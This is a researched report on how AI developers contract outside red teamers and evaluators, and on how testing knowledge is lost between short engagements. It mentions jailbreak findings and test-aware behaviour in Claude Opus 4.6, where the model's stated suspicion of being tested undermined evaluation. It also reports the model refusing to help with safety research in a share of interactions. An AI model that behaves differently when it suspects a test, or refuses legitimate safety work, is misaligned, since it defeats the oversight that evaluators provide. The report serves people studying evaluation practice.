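# Short-term contracts and the loss of knowledge in AI safety testing

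## Who tests AI models for safety, and on what terms are they hired?

Red teaming means attacking or probing a system to find its failures before others do. The name comes from war games in which a "red" team plays the enemy, and people in computer security used it long before AI developers did. Red teamers test an AI model mostly by writing inputs that might get it to produce something harmful, such as help with a weapon or a stranger's private data. Developers of the largest models do some of this testing before major releases and publish part of what they learn in a system card, a report on the model's abilities, risks and tests.

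Outsiders do much of the safety testing of AI models. Developers often hire them for an engagement, a single contract for testing with a set scope, start and end dates, and something to deliver. The engagement finishes, the model ships, and some months later the developer puts together a team for the next model, which may or may not include the same people. The worry is that knowledge is lost between engagements. A tester who has spent two weeks attacking a model knows which attacks nearly worked and which fixes looked weak, and probably only part of that reaches the final report. Institutional knowledge is what an organisation can still use after the people who learned it have left. It is unclear how much of it separate engagements build up, and hardly anyone has measured this directly for AI testing.

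### Red teaming and its neighbours

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model scored 0.84 on 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, asked without any attempt to trick it. The model card for Amazon's first Nova models (Amazon, 2025) separates testing from red teaming on roughly this basis, using fixed benchmarks for requests whose harmful purpose is plain and red teaming for requests that hide it. Much of a red teamer's job is finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from causing harm.

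Probing by subject experts is more like a capability evaluation than it looks. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel of experts to try their own biological scenarios and score how much the model would help a novice, compared with someone like themselves. The panel used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which answers even harmful requests, so they had no refusals to get around. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes this work from red teaming, in which testers stress-test particular safeguards and supply data for later evaluations.

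An audit checks an organisation's claims and procedures against a standard, and the auditor may never use the model itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, leaves audits out of its account of third-party assessment. It does include a similar practice it calls "confirmation", in which outsiders rerun a developer's tests, review its methods, or follow its reasoning from the results to the decision to release. OpenAI used this kind of review for its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. It asked outside assessors to critique its worst-case experiments rather than repeat them because, it says, few organisations beyond the major labs have the infrastructure to run them.

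Developers use these labels loosely. Krishna and colleagues describe Nemesys Insights, a risk-assessment firm, as an independent auditor of Nova Premier, but Nemesys mainly tested the model's capabilities. It picked 120 biology prompts and had three experts score each answer blind. It also did some safeguard testing by counting how often the model answered questions it should have refused.

The feature of a test that matters most for the loss of knowledge is how easily someone else could repeat it. Anyone with access can put the same 1,273 questions to the next model. But a red teamer develops an attack by responding to what the model has just done, so someone else can repeat the final prompt but not the search that led to it.

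### One campaign, step by step

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the four steps OpenAI follows in a campaign, its term for a scoped effort to test one model, one system or one area of concern. The account is concrete, but it is a company's description of its own practice, and real campaigns are presumably messier.

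OpenAI begins by choosing the team. Its staff make the first decisions about what to test, since they have seen the early results and know where the model is likely to have improved. They work from a threat model, a structured account of who might do what harm with the system and to whom, and then look for people with expertise in those risks. Testing GPT-4 required natural scientists and cybersecurity specialists, among others. With the image generator DALL-E 3, the concerns were misleading and biased pictures, so many of the people suited to testing GPT-4 would have been a poor fit. The most innocent reason for changing testers between models is that the risks have changed.

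Next, OpenAI decides which version of the model the testers will see. Training produces a series of checkpoints, or saved versions. A checkpoint without safeguards shows what the model can do without them, early enough to influence later training, but it is awkward to use and behaves differently from the eventual product. A checkpoint with some safeguards lets testers try the model's refusals, but that version won't be released either. A nearly finished system is closer to the product, though it may still lack the monitoring and enforcement used after release. Only the released system matches the product completely, and by then the public has it too. Ahmad and colleagues accept that findings on an early version may be obsolete by the time the updated system arrives. A tester's knowledge can therefore start to become outdated during a single campaign, before their contract ends.

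OpenAI tells testers what the model can do, which safeguards it has and which risks to look at first, or, in an exploratory campaign, leaves them largely free to choose what to test. Testers may use a programming interface, which lets them send prompts by script; the consumer product, which better shows what an ordinary user would see; or a purpose-built feedback platform, which can show several of the model's answers side by side. They usually report their findings in a set format that includes the prompt and the output, the category of harm, a rating of the risk, and notes on how they arrived at the rating. OpenAI's list of common elements does not include failed attacks, although a conscientious tester could presumably add them as context.

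Last, OpenAI turns the findings into evaluations. Staff check whether an existing policy covers each example. If none does, they have to decide whether to write a new policy or change how the model should behave. For DALL-E 3, open-ended red teaming had exposed gaps around misinformation, self-harm imagery and jailbreaks that produced sexual content. OpenAI had GPT-4 generate many more prompts like the ones the red teamers had written. The language model that writes requests for DALL-E 3 was supposed to refuse such prompts or rewrite them safely, and a GPT-4 classifier checked whether it did. OpenAI could rerun this test cheaply without red teamers. It built such tests only for selected areas, so they did not cover everything the red teamers found.

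Some of the requests OpenAI used to test GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, still came from human red teaming. OpenAI also reports running regression tests on the model, which repeat earlier tests to see whether a fixed failure has come back.

There is no fifth step in which the people who found a failure return to attack the fix, though this may still happen. Red teamers once got past the defences of a DALL-E system with "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the defences before release, but Ahmad and colleagues do not mention who tested the stronger version.

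### The people who do it

In-house teams come closest to keeping testing knowledge permanently. Amazon had data analysts and subject experts attack its first Nova models in regular rounds, and over time they developed more than 300 distinct techniques, which they tried one at a time and chained together. It also built an automated red teamer, a language model that generates new attack prompts from ones people have already found to work. Employees may resign, but their jobs are not set to end when the model ships. In-house testing is sometimes the only option, because intellectual property or legal constraints can make it impractical to bring in outsiders.

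AI developers bring in large numbers of individual experts for their particular knowledge. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red teamers who spoke 45 languages between them, according to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). No company is likely to keep that range of people on its payroll. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says developers can call on specialists "without maintaining large standing teams across every possible risk domain". This is a fair argument for hiring experts task by task, and anyone arguing against short contracts has to address it.

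The non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is known for measuring how long a task an AI system can complete, and it has tested or reviewed models for OpenAI and Amazon. OpenAI also signed voluntary agreements with two government bodies, the American and British AI safety institutes, in August 2024. In July 2025 it gave the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI's team used that access to learn how the system was built, later red-teamed the released version, and continued to probe it afterwards.

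Bug bounties are open contests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offers $25,000 to the first person who finds a single prompt that gets the model to answer five biological safety questions without setting off its moderation. Someone who tries for weeks and fails may get nothing. By contrast, OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, and the payment never depends on the result. Some assessors decline it as a matter of policy.

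The last group is specialist firms, and Amazon has been unusually open about the ones it hires. The table compares the work Amazon describes for its first Nova models with the outside testers it names in its December 2025 technical report on Nova 2. One of the four, the Gomes Group, is a university laboratory rather than a firm.

| Tester | Work on the first Nova models | Named again for Nova 2? |
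|---|---|---|
| ActiveFence | More than 9,700 adversarial prompts across 20 categories | Yes |
| Deloitte | 30 questions bearing on biological weapons, then a closer look at the worrying answers | No |
| Gomes Group, Carnegie Mellon University | Chemistry tests using 39 hazardous and 362 common chemicals | No |
| Nemesys Insights | Two scenarios about illicit radioactive or nuclear material, with eight experts and a six-hour planning exercise | Yes |

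Amazon says it "maintained partnerships" for testing on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but it does not list all the partners, so a tester whose name is missing has not necessarily left. It also names several new testers, including Innodata, Gray Swan and Chatterbox Labs. This suggests that Amazon keeps some of its testers and also brings in new ones.

Nemesys is the most instructive case because it came back at least twice and did different work each time. Its published work on the first Nova models concerned radiological and nuclear material, and for Nova Premier it tested biology. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) then reports a far larger Nemesys study, with nearly 800 participants. The model stayed below Amazon's overall danger threshold, but its help improved the scientific and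 technical parts of planning a radiological attack, and Amazon added filters and monitoring in response. Because the test had changed, the published reports do not settle whether this ability was new in Nova 2 Lite or whether Nova Premier also had it and nobody had checked.

### What makes contracting episodic

Episodic contracting means buying tests as separate engagements, with no standing commitment between them. This lack of commitment is distinct from short engagements and changes of testers, though the term can suggest all three, and each may do a different kind of harm. A tester with too little time may never get beyond the obvious attacks. Without a commitment to another engagement, neither side has much reason to prepare for one. When testers leave, they take with them whatever they did not write down.

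An engagement can have one of these features without the others. The GPT-5.5 bounty was nominally short, with applications open from 23 April to 22 June 2026. But OpenAI also invited a vetted list of "trusted bio red-teamers", so some participants may well have attacked earlier models.

GPT-4o went the other way. Its red teamers had access to successive snapshots for several months, which is generous, and OpenAI has published no promise that any of them would work on the model after it. (How much time testers typically get is a large subject in itself.)

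Amazon used METR and Nemesys for both Nova Premier and Nova 2, but there is no public sign of a standing contract with either. Amazon may have one with each of them, or it may have hired them again because it liked their work. The same people may not have returned, either. Amazon names organisations rather than individuals, so an outsider could not tell whether Nemesys sent an entirely new set of experts each time.

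Chatterbox Labs tested Amazon's Nova 2 models throughout their development. *Integrating Safety Testing into GenAI Development*, by Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues, contrasts this with the typical arrangement, in which outsiders test a final or near-final checkpoint. Chatterbox installed its testing software inside Amazon's network, and a joint team ran it on each version of the models and met bi-weekly to go over the results. The Amazon members never saw the test prompts, so that Amazon could not train its models on them. The paper's authors work for the two companies and naturally think well of the arrangement, but it does show that a developer can keep outside testers at work throughout a model family's development. The paper does not discuss whether the arrangement carried over to the next family.

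Alice's *Validate Model Safety and Benchmark Against Competitors for Responsible Deployment* (2026), a testing firm's advertisement for its work on Nova Premier, presents the testers' lack of "model familiarity" as a merit. This suggests that vendors expect buyers to want testers who are new to a model, though an advertisement is poor evidence that such testers find more problems.

### OpenAI's Red Teaming Network

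OpenAI recognized some of this problem early. In 2023 it invited experts to join a Red Teaming Network, which it presented as an alternative to "one-off engagements and selection processes prior to major model deployments". Members would help at various stages of a model's development. Between campaigns they could discuss general red teaming practices and findings with one another, which is a modest way to keep knowledge circulating. OpenAI sought chemists, lawyers, linguists, child safety specialists and many others, and did not require experience with AI.

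Members might contribute as little as 5 to 10 hours a year, and OpenAI told applicants that even five would be valuable. It told members not to expect to test every new model, saying it would choose people to suit each project and would "emphasize new perspectives" in later campaigns. OpenAI paid members for the projects they joined, usually under a non-disclosure agreement, but announced no retainer for the time between projects.

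The Network kept a permanent list of testers but called on them only for separate projects. A developer with a vetted list can bring in a virologist within days, when finding one might otherwise take weeks, and it can call the same virologist again. But nothing in the published terms made a second call likely, and the stated preference for new perspectives made one somewhat less likely. Someone who tested one model for five hours and was not called again until two models later would have been, for most purposes, a new tester.

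It is unclear what became of the Network. Applications closed on 1 December 2023, and OpenAI noted that it might reopen them soon. In April 2025 OpenAI still described the Network in the present tense, as part of how it tests models before release. Seven months later, its long post on external testing referred only to "structured red teaming efforts" and did not name the Network. The application form was still marked closed in June 2026. OpenAI does not seem to have announced either a second intake or an end to the Network. The Network may continue with its original members, or OpenAI may have merged it into lists like the one it used for the biology bounty.

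OpenAI still uses red teaming, and it put GPT-5.5 through targeted red teaming in cybersecurity and biology (*GPT-5.5 System Card*, 2026). But its more recent attempt at continuity relies on organisations. In November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside evaluators who will work on its premises. The scheme has no obvious place for an individual expert, such as a chemist, who can spare only five hours a year.

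## How much time do outside testers get, and how often do they start again?

In cases with published figures, outside organisations have recently had between three working days and about four weeks to test a new model before its release. Nearly all of these cases involve OpenAI or Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The figures are hard to compare because they measure different things.

The access window is the period between the first and last dates on which a tester can use the model. Working time is the part of the window that the tester spends testing, and weekends, broken connections or other projects can make it much shorter than the window itself. Testers often have even less time with the final version, since developers tend to hand over an earlier checkpoint and continue training. The interval between releases determines how often a tester has to start again and how long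 the knowledge from the previous round must last.

### Eleven days in November 2025

METR says its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, took two weeks. According to its dated log, METR got an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR to treat the newer checkpoint as final. The next day OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally run its evaluations again. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

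METR had eleven days of access before that report. For eight of those days it had the final version of the model, and for four it knew that version was final. Everything in the published report dates from after the bug notice, except results that METR labels as coming from the early checkpoint. The notice came two days before the preliminary report went out. Someone who read only "two weeks" would overestimate how long METR spent with the released model.

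METR coped fairly well, mainly because it already had its tests. It has AI models attempt 170 software tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. It then estimates the "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, against 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 that summer. The margin of error is wide (75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes), but METR could at least place the new model on a trend based on several years of data. A tester with a suite like this can build on earlier work even after a gap of three months.

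METR still had to repeat some of the groundwork. On 5 November it sent OpenAI a checklist of questions about how it had trained the model and whether anything might make the results misleading. METR received answers to the most critical questions on 10 November, more than halfway through the eleven days.

METR also left out of its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation a risk it had assessed for GPT-5, that the model might sabotage work inside the company that built it. It did so partly because a convincing assessment might need "much deeper engagement and collaboration with the developer". METR does not say that more days alone would have been enough.

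### The published times

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects the testing times that developers and evaluators have made public. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did much of the research. Miclchen made spot checks and corrections, and tells readers to consult the originals. The entries for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and those for the British institute and Apollo Research on Claude Opus 4.6, agree with METR's and Anthropic's own accounts. Most of the other rows below are based on the passages miclchen quotes.

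UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive or scheme, and SecureBio works on biosecurity. A dash marks a figure that miclchen does not give.

| Model | Outside tester | Access window | Working time | Checkpoints | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Individual experts | Recruiting began August 2022 | — | — | March 2023 |
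| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Unnamed groups | "A number of weeks" | — | 1 | February 2024 |
| GPT-4o | More than 100 red teamers | Early March to late June 2024 | — | Several | 13 May 2024 |
| o1-mini | METR | 28 August to 9 September 2024 | — | — | 12 September 2024 |
| o1-preview | METR | 3 to 9 September 2024 | — | — | 12 September 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | — | Mostly a single week | — | February 2025 |
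| GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days | — | 1 | February 2025 |
| o3 and o4-mini | METR | — | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | — | April 2025 |
| GPT-5 | METR | From 10 July 2025 | Three weeks | — | 7 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | From 22 September 2025 | Less than a week | 1 | 29 September 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | From 4 November 2025 | Two weeks | 2 | November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | From 13 November 2025 | 8 days | — | 24 November 2025 |
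| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One week | At least 2–3 days of red teaming | — | 24 November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | — | 3 working days | 1, then the final version | 5 February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week | — | — | 5 February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | From 24 January 2026 | — | 2 | 5 February 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April 2026 | — | 2 | April 2026 |

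The early rows, for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, give dates for large groups of individual experts, while most of the later rows describe a single organisation running its own evaluations. The dates therefore don't establish a steady fall in testing time from months to days. A red teamer who spent two afternoons on GPT-4o in April 2024 falls inside the same four-month window as one who worked on it throughout. About six weeks of that window came after the launch on 13 May.

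The time outside organisations get with each model has gone up and down. METR had twelve days with o1-mini in 2024 and a week with GPT-4.5, then about three weeks each with o3 and GPT-5. Its window for GPT-5 was the longest recent one, since it received the first checkpoint four weeks before release, though it is unclear whether its access lasted until release day. Microsoft's red team also spent "several weeks" on GPT-5, with more than 70 experts, but Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and not really an outsider. The British institute's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days for Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6.

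OpenAI said METR's work on o3 and o4-mini lasted 15 days, while METR said it lasted three weeks, which is 40% longer. They may have started counting at different points.

Usage limits can also restrict how much a tester does in a day of access. In a 2025 company survey by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said its outside evaluators had higher usage quotas than ordinary customers but still had caps. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI reported having no limits. A cap matters more in a short engagement because testers have fewer days over which to spread their queries.

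### The Financial Times report of April 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had just days for their evaluations, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* compares six months of testing for GPT-4 with days for o3. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one current tester who called the change "reckless".

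The sources also complained about OpenAI's specialised misuse tests. The company had committed to fine-tuning models (training them further on chosen data) to see how dangerous someone could make them, but according to the report it had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave a fine-tuned result for GPT-4o but none for newer models, so the company had apparently not repeated this expensive test on the models where the result mattered more.

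A former technical employee also objected to testing checkpoints that OpenAI then developed further. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. That may have been true of o3, but it is not safe to assume in general. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that some snapshots did better on evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and others on hacking or autonomy. However, Anthropic took these snapshots throughout training, so they probably differed more than two late checkpoints would.

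OpenAI said automated testing had helped it test faster. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between pace and thoroughness. OpenAI also made the case for automation in April 2025, when it updated its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks. It said it was improving models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its evaluations had to keep up. It planned to use a growing suite of automated tests, with expert-led "deep dives" to check that the tests measured the right things.

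This answer is reasonable for tests that already exist, since rerunning a question set does not take six months. It is weaker for red teaming, because OpenAI can automate an attack only after someone has found it.

The comparison with GPT-4 also seems to mix different quantities. GPT-4's whole testing period lasted six months, while "days" was the time particular staff and outside groups got with a later model, so the two numbers can't be used to calculate a percentage cut. METR's short windows with the o1 models came seven months before the newspaper's report, so the change was not new for at least one outside evaluator. The claim that OpenAI was testing faster is well supported, since it has eight sources and the company defended its speed instead of denying it.

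### One evaluator's year

An evaluator with three engagements a year, each lasting three weeks, would have early access to a new model for 9 weeks out of 52, or 17% of the time. METR's calendar for 2025 was very close to this.

METR's *Evaluation reports* page lists six evaluations in partnership with developers that year, published on 31 January, 27 February, 4 April, 16 April, 7 August and 19 November. Four of them were of new OpenAI models, and their published lengths add up to nine weeks: one for GPT-4.5, three for o3 and o4-mini, three for GPT-5 and two for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The week on Claude 3.7 Sonnet brings the total to ten, if it did not overlap with other work. The OpenAI total drops to just under eight weeks with OpenAI's figure of 15 days for o3 and the November log's figure of eleven days for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The January report, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, would add to the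 total, but miclchen gives no length for it.

The gaps between engagements are long compared with the engagements themselves. OpenAI released o3 in mid-April, and METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint about 12 weeks later, on 10 July. After METR shared its preliminary GPT-5 results on 1 August, another 95 days passed before it received the first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Between periods of special access, METR's staff still had plenty of chances to practise testing. They evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba without any company's involvement, and they could use OpenAI's released models like anyone else. Special access added unreleased checkpoints, the model's visible reasoning, and a developer that answered questions.

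METR also takes no payment for these evaluations, so it relies on other funding to keep going. An individual contractor on the same schedule would have nine weeks of work a year and would need to find other work for the remaining 43. METR's experience is therefore a poor guide to that of freelance red teamers, who are most exposed to intermittent contracts.

The British institute had to start again more often with Anthropic's models, roughly every two months. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 within 129 days. The institute had at most seven days to test the first model before its release, eight for the second and three working days for the third.

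### Why Apollo gave no verdict on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave Apollo Research an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January. It released the model on 5 February, twelve days after the first checkpoint. Apollo's testing time was shorter than that, according to miclchen.

In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, meaning no flagrant case of the model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. But the model often wrote that it thought it was being tested, so its good behavior was weak evidence of how it would behave otherwise. Apollo concluded that it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which it expected would take "a significant amount of time" to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment. Apollo and Anthropic agreed on a statement for the system card that the testing should not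 count as evidence either way.

The British institute produced findings after only three working days with the same model. It found no sabotage of safety research in its tasks, but Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Opus 4.5. The institute later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final version. It acknowledged that it had tried a small number of sabotage scenarios and that the model might behave differently if it recognised a test.

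The two results are consistent if the institute could use tasks it already had, as the comparison with two earlier models suggests. A few days are enough to run an existing test on a new model, and the result is more useful because the same tester has earlier results to compare it with. Testers need longer when the model has changed in a way that makes existing tests uninformative. Apollo had tested Sonnet 4.5 the previous September, and that experience presumably helped it see quickly that its results would mean little, but developing a new test would still have taken much more work.

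Even with more time, Apollo might not have completed the assessment. Testing a model that can tell it is being tested is an open research problem, and a team could easily spend a month on it and fail. Anthropic called the work difficult and said it remained interested in testing with Apollo. But the release schedule left Apollo no time to try, and Anthropic released the model without Apollo's verdict.

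### Twenty business days

Two documents from 2025 give a figure for how long an evaluation should take. The more prominent is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose to sign. Its Appendix 3.4, as quoted by miclchen, calls "a period of at least 20 business days" appropriate for "most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Systemic risks are, roughly, the large-scale dangers posed by the most capable models. "Most" allows exceptions, and "appropriate" is weaker than "required".

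AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluations, has similar wording. In the passage miclchen quotes, it describes 20 business days or more as "often necessary" to complete an evaluation, but only for "substantially novel systems". A developer could argue that a modest update to an existing model does not qualify. METR (2025) notes in a progress report that its staff contributed to the standard. Evaluators know best how long their work takes, but they also have an interest in asking for more time.

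Twenty business days is four weeks if there are no holidays. GPT-5 is the only recent model in the table that comes close. There were exactly 20 business days from METR's first checkpoint to the day before release, though METR says its own work took three weeks. The log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covers nine business days up to the preliminary report. SecureBio had six with GPT-5.5, without adjusting for Easter, and the British institute had three with Opus 4.6. Given the Code's wording, these shortfalls do not show that anybody broke it.

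In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) read the Code more strictly, at one point describing the 20 days as a requirement for most evaluations. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. Such evaluators can use ready-made prompts and public benchmarks but usually lack the time to design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun failed tests. With longer access, they could build tests for the particular model and repeat them often enough to trust the results.

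The Opus 4.6 case fits this account closely, but other cases fit it less well. METR reran its tests within days of the bug notice in November 2025. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the British institute needed only six hours of expert red teaming to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that would let users get around OpenAI's safeguards on hacking. Charnock and colleagues reason from what evaluators say they had to leave out. Their conclusion is plausible, but they do not compare what the same team finds in one week and in four, so the size of the effect is unknown.

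The testing of GPT-5.5 also shows that time with the final version can matter more than total time. OpenAI said it had fixed the jailbreak that the British institute's staff had found. It also said its own outside red teamers had confirmed that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking. The institute was unable to test that configuration properly. It might have learned whether the fix worked from a day or two with the launch configuration, but not from another month with the earlier version.

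Charnock and colleagues mention several drawbacks of longer windows, including the staff time needed to oversee outsiders, the risk of leaks and the possible delay to a release. They also point out that a developer may change a model considerably over 20 business days, which can make early findings obsolete. A sensible compromise would be to do the slow work on an early checkpoint and repeat the important tests on the final one, but this only works if the tester is still there and still has access at the end.

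They also argue for stable access, meaning that outsiders can keep using a model after a newer one has replaced it. This would help other researchers replicate results. It would also let a tester who finds a weakness in a new model check whether the previous one had it.

### Signs of a slower pace

Some movement in the other direction began in the summer of 2026. In June the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners, with officials approving access customer by customer. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, calls this the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. A staged release like this lets some outsiders use the real product before everyone else, but these partners are customers and may have no interest in attacking it.

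OpenAI then began to slow down its work. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* tied the speed of that work to new safeguards, after preliminary evidence that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that further evaluations had confirmed this and that the model would need stronger safeguards. In *The AI policy window is open*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, added that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company. Lehane also wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, "as we have done before".

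Slower releases would not necessarily give outside testers more days, because a company could spend the extra weeks on its own evaluations or on security. Testers would start again less often, but if engagements stayed the same length, the gaps between them would be longer, giving people more time to move on and forget what they had learned.

### What the undisclosed cases could change

These findings depend on a small, self-selected set of cases. miclchen includes only models with a published testing time, whether specific or approximate, and warns that many others had outside testing of unknown length. The list has one Google model, from early 2024, and none from Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. It ends with GPT-5.5, before the faster and more unusual events of summer and autumn 2026.

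In the Future of Life Institute survey, Zhipu AI reported giving an outside evaluator more than three weeks of continuous access, which would be longer than nearly every period in the table. It declined to name its testers, so nobody can confirm this with them. OpenAI chose the answer "more than two weeks" for o3. xAI said it had commissioned no independent testing before release. The cases missing from the table therefore probably include some long engagements and some models that had no independent testing before release.

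Eleven engagements in the table date from 2025 or later and have a published length. Using whichever length the developer or tester gave, the median is about a week. Just ten undisclosed engagements of a month each would raise it to three weeks. Chatterbox Labs worked on Amazon's Nova 2 models throughout their development, and the embedded assessors that OpenAI named in November 2026 may have far longer access than earlier evaluators did.

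It is hard to guess whether published testing times are biased toward short periods or long ones. Evaluators have good reason to report a short period, because it warns readers not to rely too heavily on the results, and less need to mention a long one, such as three months. Developers have the opposite incentive.

The list has the least information about individual experts. It has nothing on their time after GPT-4o, and for GPT-4o it gives only the dates for the whole group. The most useful figures for understanding episodic contracting would be the hours a contracted chemist or virologist spends on one model and the number of models that come out before they are called back.

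## What do testers learn, and who keeps it when the contract ends?

A long gap between engagements does less harm if somebody has kept what the last tester learned. The developer keeps some of that knowledge in the report it paid for. Whether the rest is kept depends on what the tester wrote down and how the contract allows them to use it afterwards.

### What an engagement produces

The last column of this table is partly inferred from OpenAI's contract terms and reporting format, because nobody seems to have surveyed testers about what they kept.

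| What the tester produces or learns | Can they write it down? | Who usually has it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Reported failures | Yes, this is the job | The developer, and perhaps the testing firm, which can't use them freely |
| Full transcripts | Yes, software can record them | The developer, the testing firm or both |
| Attempts that failed | Yes, but it is tedious and developers may not ask | Often nobody, in any usable form |
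| Judgements of severity | The rating, yes; the reasons, partly | The developer has the rating and the individual has most of the reasons |
| Tools and scripts | Yes | The testing firm, or the developer if they count as work done under the contract |
| Familiarity with this developer's systems | Partly | The individual, until the systems change |
| A general sense of where models break | Only a little | The individual |

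The developer does not always have every transcript, even though the model usually runs on its computers. OpenAI gave some of the outside teams that tested GPT-5 "zero-data retention", an arrangement in which a company does not store users' prompts or the model's answers. This helps keep the test questions out of the next model's training, but it also means that the tester may have the only copy of a transcript.

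Failed attempts are probably the most underrated item in the table. An attack that nearly worked is a good place for the next tester to start, because a small change in the model might make it succeed. A list of hopeless attacks is also useful, because it can save the next team a few days.

The last two rows are mostly tacit knowledge, meaning skill or judgement that its holder cannot fully write down. The red teamers interviewed for *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) described their way of investigating as intuitive, adaptive and "developed over time". Someone who works like this may struggle to explain why they thought of a particular prompt.

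Other knowledge stays with one person only because they haven't told anyone yet. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. One of them, at an outside red-teaming firm, needed large amounts of convincing false information to feed into a system, but good examples were scarce. He had ChatGPT write many versions of each one and told his colleagues, who all adopted the method. It takes one sentence to explain, but the firm would have lost it if he had left before telling anyone.

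### An invented example

The following case is an illustration, and the tester, the model and the developer are all invented. A developer hires a chemist for ten working days. The model refuses a direct question about a dangerous reaction, but on the fourth day she finds that it will supply a missing step after spending an hour helping her edit a laboratory manual. Information can drop out at each of these points:

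1. On day 4 she has already tried about 60 other conversations. In two of them the model started to answer and then stopped. The reporting form asks for attacks that worked, so she leaves these out.
2. On day 5 she rates the finding "moderate", because the step is in textbooks. She suspects that the same approach would get something worse out of the model, but she can't prove it and doesn't mention it.
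3. On day 9 a member of the developer's staff files her report with eleven others under "long conversations". She thought the editing task mattered more than the length, and that detail disappears.
4. In week 4 the developer trains the model to refuse her prompt and some close variants. She would have tried a translation task next, but her contract ended two weeks ago and nobody else thinks of it.
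5. In month 3 the staff member who filed the report moves to another team. The reasons for the rating survive in a message thread that nobody will look for.
6. In month 8 a different chemist arrives to test the next model. The old prompt fails, as it should, so the developer considers the problem fixed. The new chemist never hears about the two near misses, one of which would now work.

By then the first chemist may be testing a competitor's model, and her old contract forbids her to discuss any of this with her new client.

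No public record seems to follow a real finding through to the next model, so it is unclear how often each loss occurs. Some of the interviews by Ren and colleagues suggest that testers have reasons not to test for old failures. A manager told one outside expert to use his imagination, since engineers would already have fixed any attack documented online. This advice is sensible for finding new failures, but it leaves old ones unchecked unless the developer tests them separately.

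Information can also be lost before anyone writes a report. Another contracted tester described breaking into a weather prediction system and pausing its sensors. Managers then angrily ordered his team to stop the attacks. On the fifth day of a different project, a tester's boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win. A firm that hopes for more work from the same client has a reason to comply.

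### The contract terms OpenAI published

In November 2025 OpenAI published three clauses from its agreements with outside testers. It called them illustrative, so individual contracts may differ. The clauses seem to come from at least two agreements, since two call the tester a "Supplier" and the third refers to a "Receiving Party".

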